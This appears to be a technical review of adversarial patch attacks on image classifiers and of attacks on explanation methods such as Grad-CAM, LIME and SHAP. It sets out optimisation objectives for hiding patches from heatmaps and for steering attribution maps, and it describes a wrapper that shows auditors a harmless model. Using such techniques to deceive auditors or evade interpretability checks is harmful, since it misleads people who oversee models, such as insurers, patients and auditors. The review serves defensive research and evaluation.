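The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so SpaNN's 96.7% accuracy means its false alarm rate and miss rate add up to about 6.7%. It was almost as accurate on patches that had failed to change the label, whereas Themis fell to 59.2% and Jedi to 49.8%. SpaNN can therefore warn of an attempted attack, but it does not remove the patch.

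Computation time rises with the number of thresholds, not the number of patches. On all single-patch pictures, including failed attacks, accuracy was 93.4% with four thresholds, 95.8% with ten and 96.6% with 20. Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten as a compromise. When they trained the 20-threshold version without attacked pictures, accuracy fell to 93.8%, so most of its performance does not depend on having seen a similar patch.

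SpaNN was also tested against patches optimised to evade it, and these patches lost effectiveness faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them. The test used an object detector with one patch per object, so it does not show how well SpaNN would resist an adaptive attack on an image classifier.

### Separating a patch from a robot's arm

The robot-control defence in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* checks the camera picture against the robot's joint sensors. From the joint positions, the robot's shape and the camera's calibration, it calculates which tiles of the picture should contain the wrist and gripper. It then gives each tile $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ for how closely the model's visual features resemble those of the robot. The weights add up to 1, and the inconsistency score is

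$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile in the expected robot area. If 90% of the weight lies on the robot and 10% on a patch ten tiles away, $D$ is about 3.2 tiles.

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence applies SmoothGrad to $D$ instead of to a class score. It then masks the highest-ranked tiles by stopping the model's attention layers from using them. The defence excludes the expected robot area from masking so that the real arm stays visible despite its high attribution, but a patch stuck on the wrist or gripper would also go unmasked.

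The researchers set the threshold using clean pictures with random noise patches, so calibration required no attacked pictures. In simulations with two control models, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, the defence detected 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked frames, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. Under attack, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of its tasks without the defence and between 40% and 75% with it, depending on the attack and the type of task. When there was no attack, the defence changed OpenVLA's success rates by at most three percentage points.

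A physical robot was tested on putting a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot then completed 16 of them. The results are promising, but they come from one task and one type of attack.

The defence needs less computation on unattacked frames, because it computes attributions only after it detects an inconsistency. Each time it locates a patch, it averages gradients over 16 noisy copies of the frame, and it runs the vision network again after each masking step.

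In the same study, local gradients smoothing did poorly on several patches for OpenVLA, which looked smoother than those for $\pi_0$. As a detector, it had an average ROC-AUC as low as 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the camera with the joint sensors does not depend on sharp detail, but it can miss an attack that changes the model's perception of the duck or the bowl but not of the robot.

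### Inconspicuous patches

Dutta and Zhang tested patches that blend into the picture around them. In a study, 28 people with a background in machine learning identified the attacked picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches that limited each pixel change to 16/255 of the brightness range.

The peak of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the inconspicuous patch in about 70% of the attacked pictures, averaged over four networks. The rate was 54% on ResNet-50, 72% to 73% on VGG16 and Swin-Tiny, and 81% on Swin-Base. A detector that only drew a box around the peak would often miss the patch.

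However, these patches still contained the peak more often than chance would predict. Each covered 14% of the picture, but on ResNet-50 the patch contained the peak in 46% of cases, about three times the rate for a randomly chosen point. Dutta and Zhang also do not specify which class the maps in this test explain. A map for the original label could stay on the object even if the patch caused the wrong label.

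They then applied six defences to patches made for ResNet-50 with "toaster" as the target class. The table compares the inconspicuous patches with ordinary ones made using Brown and colleagues' method. Without a defence, both kinds had an attack success rate above 99%.

| Defence | How it locates a patch | Ordinary patch, success after defence | Inconspicuous patch, success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
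| Jujutsu | Classifier's saliency (SmoothGrad) | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Hayes's defence | Classifier's saliency (guided backpropagation) | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| SAC | Separate network trained to outline patches | 2.7% | 100% |
| DiffPAD | Image-generating diffusion model | 33.2% | 98.6% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model guided by text | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| Jedi | Entropy of the picture | 46.8% | 78.6% |

The two defences that use the classifier's saliency were the best against ordinary patches, but they failed against most of the inconspicuous ones. The other four defences failed as well, so avoiding the heatmap cannot be the only reason that inconspicuous patches escape detection. These patches also lack the strong colours and textures that the other four defences detect.

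Jujutsu may also have failed because Dutta and Zhang optimised each inconspicuous patch for a single picture, and the patch may lose its effect when Jujutsu moves it to another picture. The labels of the two pictures would then differ, and Jujutsu would treat the attacked picture as clean even if it had found the patch. This could explain why almost every attack survived, although the Grad-CAM peak lay on the patch in nearly half of the ResNet-50 pictures.

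The low success rates for ordinary patches can also overstate how well the defences work. An attack counts as successful here only if the classifier still reports "toaster", so a defence that changes "toaster" to another wrong label counts as having stopped the attack. This helps explain why the success rate against Hayes's defence was only 1.4%, even though he found that it restored only about half of the labels when a patch covered 10% of the picture.

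Dutta and Zhang made the patches before applying the defences and did not optimise them against any of the six, so an adaptive attack might do even better. These results do not rule out certified defences, which prove that no patch within stated limits can change the output.

The inconspicuous patches are much harder to use outside a computer than an ordinary printed sticker. The attacker needs white-box access and must make a new patch for each picture. Making one for Swin-Base took about 19 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. On that network, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time when the patch covered 14% of the picture, and 72.2% when it covered 2%. Dutta and Zhang also printed patches for five kinds of object and photographed them from different viewpoints. These patches changed the label in 70% of cases on average, but they started from a sticker design, and any wrong label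 counted as a success. The test used only five pictures per object.

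## Patches optimised to stay out of the heatmap

Hayes, Chou et al. and Chen et al. all look for a patch where the saliency map is bright. An attacker who can compute the same map can optimise a patch to produce the target label without brightening the map. Subramanya et al. did this with Grad-CAM to find out whether an attacker could hide a patch from it, and whether Grad-CAM shows what caused a label.

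### A test with a known cause

A patch lets researchers check a heatmap against a known cause of the classifier's prediction, which they don't have for an ordinary photograph. Subramanya and colleagues pasted a 64×64 patch into a corner of each picture, usually away from the main object. In one photograph, the patch changed the label from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball". The two versions differed only inside the patch, so the researchers expected a reliable heatmap for "soccer ball" to highlight the patch.

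Faint perturbations of the whole picture do not offer this control, and neither do perturbations that change the map but preserve the label. Subramanya and colleagues also tried a faint perturbation that altered both the label and the Grad-CAM map for the original class. The map's overlap with the one for the clean picture, where 1 means identical, was 0.77 after an ordinary PGD attack and 0.64 after theirs. Boxes drawn around the bright area missed the labelled object in 76% of pictures after their attack, compared with 68% after PGD and 67% on clean pictures. The researchers accept that these results do not necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong, because such a perturbation can move the evidence the classifier uses.

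### Adding the heatmap to the objective

Write $\tilde{x}$ for a picture with the patch $z$ pasted in, and $m$ for the mask that marks the patch's pixels. The attack looks for the patch that minimises

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) + \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})\, m_{ij}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P_t$, which is small when the network gives the target class $t$ a high probability. In the second term, $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class, scaled so that its values add up to 1. The sum covers only the area of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to keeping that area dark.

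Because of the scaling, the second sum is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the patch. Subramanya and colleagues call this share the energy ratio and also use it to measure the results. It is 1 if all the heat lies inside the patch and 0 if none does. For a uniform map, it equals the patch's share of the picture's area, 8.2%.

The optimisation starts from random pixels and takes 750 steps. Each step moves every pixel value in the patch by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the values to the valid range so that an ordinary image file can store the colours. The attacker needs the network's gradients to find that direction.

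In a second version of the attack, any wrong label counts as success. This version lowers the original label's probability to chance level (0.1% for 1,000 classes) and suppresses the heatmap for whichever class is currently ranked first.

### How well the patches stayed hidden

The table compares ordinary patches with patches optimised to stay out of the heatmap. For VGG19, Subramanya and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and chose each target at random from the other 999 classes. For ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, they used 5,000 images and moved the patch to the top right corner. "Success" means the classifier output the target label, except in the second row, where any change of label counts.

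| Network | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch | Energy ratio, ordinary patch | Energy ratio, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| VGG19, any wrong label | 99.94% | 99.95% | 50.87% | 2.61% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 94.70% | 37.90% | 3.2% |

Hiding the patch reduced the energy ratio to about the level of a uniform map or below it on every network. How much it weakened the attack varied between networks. On VGG19, about 22% of the hidden patches failed to produce the target label, but only 3% left the original label in place, and the other 19% produced a third label. Hiding the patch did not lower the success rate when any wrong label counted as a success.

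The failures on VGG19 may come from the search rather than from a real conflict between the two goals. The published weight is $\lambda = 0.05$, so the heatmap term adds at most 0.05 to the loss. If the target is not the top label, its probability is at most 50%, and the classification term is at least 0.69. An ordinary, brightly highlighted patch that gave the target 90% confidence would have a total loss of at most 0.16, which is lower than the loss of any failed patch. A better search might therefore succeed more often.

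The energy ratios also seem to include pictures on which the attack failed, which could make the successful patches look better hidden than they were. The possible error is small, because the successful VGG19 patches would average only 8.7% even if every failed one had an energy ratio of zero. Some patches could still have been visible despite the low averages. Up to about 9% of the VGG19 pictures could have had a ratio as high as an ordinary patch's, and Subramanya and colleagues include one example in which the patch is not fully hidden.

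The researchers chose GAIN as a harder test. It is based on VGG19, and its developers used outlines of the objects in its training pictures to improve its Grad-CAM maps. It classifies pictures from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and can have several kinds of object in one picture, so the researchers used the class that the network scored lowest as the target. The extra training did not protect the network. This is not very surprising, since it learned to highlight real objects in ordinary photographs without patches.

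### Uniform heatmaps and occlusion maps

An unusually dark area in the heatmap could also reveal a patch. To avoid this, Subramanya and colleagues put a patch in the top left corner of each picture and optimised it to increase the heat in the top right corner. The top right corner's share of the heatmap rose from 1.65% with an ordinary patch to 7.57%, close to what it would be if the heat were spread evenly. The patch's own share fell from 76.96% to 14.99%, and the attack produced the target label on 83.5% of pictures.

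These maps were much more even than before, but the patch was still almost twice as bright as it would be in a uniform map. The paper's example pictures look convincing to the eye, but a program that compared brightness with area might still find something odd. The researchers did not test such a program.

They then made occlusion maps of the attacked GAIN pictures with a small black box. The optimisation had not used these maps. The patch's share of the map fell from 80.44% for ordinary patches to 31.59% for hidden ones.

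The hiding transferred only partly to occlusion maps. The energy ratio of 31.59% is nearly four times the patch's share of the area, and the average pixel inside the patch is about five times as bright as the average pixel outside it. Subramanya and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they describe the patch as hidden in both kinds of map.

The size of the box may explain some of the transfer. The version of the method the paper cites covers 11×11 pixels at a time, about 3% of the patch. If the patch repeats its pattern, the remaining 97% can keep the score high wherever the box lies. A box as large as the patch would remove the whole attack when placed directly over it.

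### One patch for many pictures

The patches so far were each made for one picture. Subramanya and colleagues also made universal patches for GAIN, one for each of the 20 classes, by adding up the losses over a set of training pictures, and tested them on new pictures. In a shorter 2020 version of the paper, they report an average attack success rate of 98.78% for ordinary patches and 93.63% for hidden ones. The average energy ratio fell from 69.58% with ordinary patches to 0.9% with hidden ones.

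The results for single classes vary more than the averages suggest.

| Target class | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch | Energy ratio, ordinary patch | Energy ratio, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 92.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Potted plant | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.9% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Boat | 98.8% | 84.5% | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Cow | 100% | 34.3% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
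| TV monitor | 100% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

The ordinary bus and potted plant patches barely appeared on the heatmap, although nobody had optimised them to stay out of it. A defender who relies on Grad-CAM could therefore miss an attack by someone who doesn't know about the defence. But for 17 of the 20 classes, the ordinary patch contained at least 47% of the heat.

The cow patch shows most clearly that fooling the classifier can conflict with staying out of the heatmap, because hiding the patch cut its success rate by about two-thirds. Excluding the cow patch, the hidden patches succeeded on 96.8% of pictures on average. It is not clear why the cow class was so difficult when the horse and sheep classes were not.

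Here, a universal patch is one that works on new pictures when placed in the same position, because the mask in the objective is fixed. The researchers did not print the patches or vary their angle. Choosing among 20 classes is also easier than choosing among 1,000. The toaster sticker fooled VGG16 when laid on a table, but these results do not show that a printed patch could do the same and also stay out of the heatmap.

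### How a patch can act without lighting up

Subramanya and colleagues show that hidden patches exist but do not explain how they work. The structure of the networks and of Grad-CAM allows at least three mechanisms, which could work together. The explanations below are inferences, not findings of the paper.

A patch can add evidence in cells it does not cover because receptive fields are wide. In VGG19, each cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 252 pixels wide. A 64×64 patch in the corner can affect 144 of the layer's 196 cells, although its influence weakens with distance.

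The earlier average-pooling example shows how little each distant cell needs to change. The toaster patch filled four of the 49 cells and supplied 120 of the 156 units of evidence for "toaster". If the energy ratio were 8.2% and the total stayed the same, the patch's cells would supply about 13 units and the other 45 cells about 143, or 3.2 units each instead of 0.8. The toaster score would be the same, but the heatmap would look flat.

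Attacks on object detectors also depend on a patch affecting distant parts of the image. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) deals with patches that do not overlap the objects they affect.

**Suppressing rival classes.** A patch can make its target label win by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose the patch's four cells supply only 0.8 units each for "toaster", the same as every other cell in the picture. The "toaster" total is then about 39 units, well below the 120 for "banana". If the patch's cells together also supply 90 units of evidence against "banana", the "banana" total drops to 30 and the label becomes "toaster".

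The toaster map would be flat, because the patch raises the toaster score no more than the background does. The banana map would not reveal the patch either, because Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the patch's negative values to zero. A map of the toaster score minus the banana score would show the patch.

Suppression alone is unlikely to produce a randomly chosen label on ImageNet, because the patch would have to push the 999 other classes below the target. It is much more useful in an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. This fits the results for VGG19, where hiding the patch from the heatmap did not make untargeted attacks less successful, and even the ordinary patches contained only about half of the heat.

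**Exploiting the averaged gradient.** A feature can matter in one place and not in another, but Grad-CAM's single weight for each feature map loses that difference. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each feature value by the gradient at its own location:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

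A feature map with ten locations might be active only at the one under the patch, with a value of 10. The gradient is 3 there and −0.5 at each of the other nine locations. HiResCAM gives the patch 10 × 3 = 30. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, (3 − 4.5)/10 = −0.15, so it gives the patch −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The Grad-CAM heatmap therefore shows nothing, even though the patch has raised the score by a large amount.

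A heatmap can be misleading even without an attacker. Draelos and Carin give examples from a network that looks for abnormalities in chest scans. Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had based two lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Averaging the gradient cannot explain all the results, however. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps when a network averages its last feature maps and then applies a single layer of weights. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every location, so averaging it loses nothing. Standard ResNets and DenseNets end this way, yet patches could stay out of the heatmap on both ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. If the heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, as is usual, HiResCAM would have missed those patches too.

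VGG19 and GAIN have several dense layers after the last feature maps, so the averaged gradient may have helped the attacker with these networks. For such networks, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations.

### Does Grad-CAM miss the true cause?

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that popular interpretation algorithms do not highlight the true cause of a prediction. A defender of Grad-CAM could reply that it shows where the evidence lies in a late layer, not which pixels produced that evidence. For ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, this reply is correct. If only 8.2% of the heat lies in the patch's cells, then most of the positive evidence for the target is in the other cells by the time it reaches the last layer. The map is accurate for that layer, but people misread it when they lay it over the photograph and assume that a bright cell shows the influence of the pixels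 underneath.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows how much a heatmap can differ from what the classifier uses. The researchers trained a network like VGG16 with some weights permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of the picture, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the blind area.

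The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the blind part. To measure the heat in the blind part, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22%, although the correct score was zero. Six related methods scored between 18% and 56%.

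HiResCAM scored zero but had the opposite fault. It left 61% of the picture blank, although the network was unable to see only 24%. The other 37% it left blank could still affect the output, because those pixels lay within the receptive fields of cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly showed that the network ignored the cells at those positions, but it therefore gave no credit to pixels that mattered. A corner patch that works through distant cells stays out of the heatmap for the same reason.

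Another possible reply is that Subramanya and colleagues test whether a heatmap explains why the label changed when someone added the patch, while a heatmap is supposed to show which parts of the finished picture support its label. These need not be the parts that changed. The difference matters most for patches made for a single picture. Moving such a patch by a single pixel can undo the attack, as with LaVAN. The label then depends on both the patch and the pixels around it, so a map that highlights some of those pixels is not simply wrong.

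An Integrated Gradients map depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were the clean picture instead of a black one, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ would be zero everywhere outside the patch. All the attribution would then fall on the patch, however well the attacker had hidden it from Grad-CAM. But a defender does not have the clean picture.

These replies help explain the failure but do little to excuse it. Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed Grad-CAM, used occlusion maps to test whether it is faithful. By that standard, the results for GAIN are damaging. Hidden patches contained 3.2% of the heat in Grad-CAM maps but 31.59% in occlusion maps, so Grad-CAM mostly missed patches that the occlusion maps still highlighted.

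The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper. They show that an attacker can make a Grad-CAM map leave out the pixels that changed a label, and that this works on several convolutional networks. They do not show this for interpretation algorithms in general, because the attack targeted only Grad-CAM and the one other method tested still partly revealed the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could manipulate the apparent reasons for a medical diagnosis, for instance to deceive an insurer, but they did not test medical images.

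### Other attempts to hide a patch

Other researchers found it harder to hide patches. Chou and colleagues tried to break their own detector on VGG-16 by optimising patches both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the heatmap. They balanced the two goals with a weight between 0 and 1, much as in the objective above. For each weight, they made 40 universal patches and applied each to 100 pictures. They counted a patch as hidden if it overlapped with less than half of the area that Grad-CAM selected. Even at the best weight, only about 10% of attempts both fooled the classifier and hid the patch. They concluded that the two goals conflict.

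Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict success rates of 78% to 95%. On VGG19, Subramanya and colleagues made a new patch for every picture, so each patch could exploit that picture's background. Their universal patches stayed in one position and attacked a classifier with only 20 classes. A universal patch for ImageNet is harder to make, and the conflict that Chou and colleagues found may apply mainly to patches of that kind. Chou and colleagues also used their own version of the attack, and their failure to find better patches does not prove that none exist.

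Chou and colleagues also tried to move the heat to another part of the picture. This worked when they changed every pixel, but when they changed only one region, the heat stayed near it. Subramanya and colleagues got a little further when they tried to brighten the opposite corner, raising it to roughly the level of a uniform map. Neither team made a patch produce a strong false hotspot far away, which is to be expected if a patch's influence weakens with distance.

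Chen and colleagues tested a similar attack on Jujutsu, which uses SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM. Their attacker reduced the saliency inside the patch and stopped once the patch was outside the detection box. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 4.9% on average, possibly because SmoothGrad computes gradients all the way back to the pixels. Moving the evidence to distant cells in a late layer does little against such a map, because the score still depends on the patch's pixels.

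That result comes from the developers of the defence, who had less reason than a real attacker to keep improving the attack. It also may not apply to patches made for a single picture. About 70% of the inconspicuous patches that Dutta and Zhang made did not contain the Grad-CAM peak, and nearly all of the inconspicuous patches got past Jujutsu.

Patches that hide an object from a detector can also show up on a heatmap. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that patches designed to stop a detector from finding people often had much higher Grad-CAM scores for "person" than the rest of the image. For many of the patch pixels, the change that lowered the detector's confidence also raised the Grad-CAM score. An attacker who wanted to lower both would have to give up some of the most useful changes to those pixels.

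## Changing the explanation while the label stays the same

A hidden patch changes the label without showing up in the heatmap, but an attacker can also change only the heatmap, either by altering the model or by slightly altering the picture. A radiologist might then see the correct diagnosis with the wrong part of the scan highlighted, and a program that monitors labels would not detect the change.

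### Faint perturbations that move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if another picture that looks the same and gets the same label can have a substantially different explanation. To find such a picture, they look for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged label}$$

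Here $I(x)$ is the attribution map, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, and $D$ measures the difference between two maps. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. In most of the examples $\epsilon$ was 8, or about 3% of the brightness range.

Ghorbani and colleagues used a different $D$ for each of three attacks:

- The top-k attack lowers the total attribution of the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map.
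- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by attribution, as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total attribution inside a region that the attacker chooses.

Each attack takes 300 small steps and keeps the result with the largest $D$ among those that preserve the label. Choosing a step requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network that used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and tested the final image on the original network.

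They attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They made the maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference picture. One of their measures was top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. They set $k$ to 1,000, about 2% of the pixels in a 224×224 picture, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%.

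Random noise with $\epsilon = 8$ reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three methods. Ghorbani and colleagues plot the attack results without giving the averages, but they describe the top-k and mass-centre attacks as far more effective than noise. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one targeted example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the bright area of the map moved to a cloud above the truck.

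The noise result suggests that maps can change a lot without an attacker, but top-k overlap exaggerates how different they look. If every bright pixel moved one place to the side, the overlap could fall close to zero while the map looked almost the same. Ghorbani and colleagues note that noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Shifts in the centre of mass matched visible changes more closely.

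Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training pictures that affected it most, rather than by producing a heatmap. For a classifier that distinguished roses from sunflowers, a perturbation with $\epsilon = 8$ left, on average, only two of the original five most influential training pictures in the top five.

They explain the fragility with the Hessian matrix $H$, which lists how fast each part of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. In a linear model, $H$ is zero, so the map never changes. In a nonlinear one, small changes to many pixels can add up, much as they do in the fast gradient sign method.

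However, the simplest model they offer as an example does not show this. Its score is $S = g(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. A perturbation can change the gradient's length but not the relative sizes of its entries, so the map stays the same once it is scaled to add up to 1. Fragility in their sense requires at least two units whose relative influence can shift.

### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

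Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by making the map resemble any target they chose. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ gives the attribution map, $h^t$ is the target map and $g$ gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps every output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Ghorbani and colleagues required only the same label, whereas this attack also tries to preserve the confidence in every class.

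For each of six attribution methods, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on VGG-16. In each run, they picked two ImageNet pictures at random and altered one until its map resembled the other's. They could, for example, give a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. Another target map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

All the pictures kept their labels, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. The researchers report the similarity between maps only in charts, but the example maps closely match their targets. They obtained similar results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

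The six methods included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. They did not include Grad-CAM, so the experiments do not show whether an attacker could draw an arbitrary picture on its much coarser map.

### Curvature and a two-input example

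Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. All the pictures with the same score for the winning class form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. An attacker can move along this surface without changing the score. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, so its direction can change along the way only if the surface bends.

For a network with softplus units, they prove that

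$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $d$ is the distance between the two pictures along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus units bend. Two pictures can be close in straight-line distance but far apart along a folded surface, which allows a larger change in the attribution map.

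The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how sharply the gradient can turn. A ReLU network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The table compares two inputs that differ by 0.01 in each value.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0.02, 0.49) |
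| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) | (0, 0.51) |

The output is the same, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees, so all the attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The points where the output equals 1.01 form an L-shaped line, and the two input points lie on either side of its corner. An image classifier has thousands of input variables and many such corners.

Whether Integrated Gradients solves the problem depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the path to each input stays on that input's side of the corner, so the attribution flips just as the gradient does. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), nearly all of both paths lies on the same side, so the attribution hardly changes. Paths through a real network probably cross many corners, and averaging over them may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest to attack.

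The theorem has limits as an explanation. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so it places no constraint on an actual ReLU network. An upper bound also cannot show that an attack will succeed, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments. And the proof covers only gradient maps, although the attack worked on the other methods too. The bound is mainly useful for suggesting a remedy, which is to make the surface smoother by using a smaller $\beta$.

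### Changing the model instead

Someone who controls the model can alter its explanations without changing the images. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes two early examples. In one, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers so that methods such as Grad-CAM and LRP produced misleading maps, with little loss of accuracy. The principle is similar to that of a hidden patch, but fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights instead of a patch's pixels.

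*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains mathematically why this is possible. Real pictures occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. The paper shows that the builder of a model can keep the model's outputs on that part unchanged while choosing how the outputs change in directions that lead away from it. The gradient includes those directions, so the builder can also choose much of the attribution map.

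Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are equal in every real picture. A model with the score $x_1$ and a model with the score $x_2$ then give identical outputs on all real pictures, but their maps highlight different pixels. A model with the score $1000x_2 - 999x_1$ also gives the same outputs, but its map assigns the two pixels very large attributions of opposite sign. Accuracy on real pictures therefore cannot distinguish these three models.

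Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) manipulated the explanations from two methods that need only a model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP divides the output among the features by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. Both usually query the model on inputs that do not look like real data.

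A dishonest developer can exploit this by adding a layer of software, called a wrapper, that sends real inputs to a biased model and inputs that look like altered copies to a harmless one. If a lender's biased model rejected real applicants by ethnicity, LIME could still attribute the decisions to income, because most of its queries would have gone to the harmless model.

One assumption that Sarpong and Commey identify in LIME is the choice of which altered inputs count as near the original. The wrapper uses that choice against the user.

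The attacks require control over different parts of the system.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the manipulation affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues | The input picture, with access to the network's gradients | The map of that picture |
| Heo and colleagues | The training of the network that users receive | Maps of many pictures |
| Slack and colleagues | The program that answers users' queries | LIME and SHAP explanations of any input |

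A patient or an insurance claimant might be able to alter a picture, but only the developer or someone with access to the developer's systems could add a wrapper or fine-tune the network. Checking the pictures for perturbations would not reveal either change, because the pictures are genuine. An auditor who could read the wrapper's code would probably notice that it treats some queries differently, but a fine-tuned network would look like an ordinary set of weights.

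### An attack without gradients

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, designed an attack that does not need the network's weights or gradients. The attacker needs the model's predictions, its attribution maps and a collection of other pictures. The attack has four steps:

1. Classify the picture and find the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From the collection, choose a picture that the model assigns to the runner-up class with very high confidence.
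3. Compute that picture's attribution map and select a chosen share of its highest positive values.
4. Blend the second picture into the original at those positions, giving it a small weight $\alpha$.

Altering each picture takes only one step because the method uses no optimisation. Pesce and colleagues tested pictures from 500 ImageNet classes on ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They measured how much each map changed by summing the absolute differences and dividing by the original map's total. On this measure, two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. For comparison, they added random noise.

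The table gives results at $\alpha = 0.06$ for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference pictures. The confidence figures are average changes, in percentage points, for the originally predicted class.

| Network | Share of positive values used | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
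| ResNet-18 | 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20% | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27 | 0.68 |

The attack clearly beat noise of the same nominal strength on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-18, however, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did at every tested $\alpha$ when the share was 1% or 5%, the settings where the perturbation should be hardest to see. The claim that the attack significantly outperforms noise therefore does not hold for all the results.

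The attack also changed the model's confidence more than noise did. Stronger noise could change the map about as much as the attack, with a similar change in confidence. On ViT-B/16, one noise setting changed the map by 118.8% and the confidence by 2.44 points, while one attack setting changed them by 109.3% and 2.41 points. But the noise covered more of the picture and may have been easier to see. Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with a standard image-similarity score rather than by asking people.

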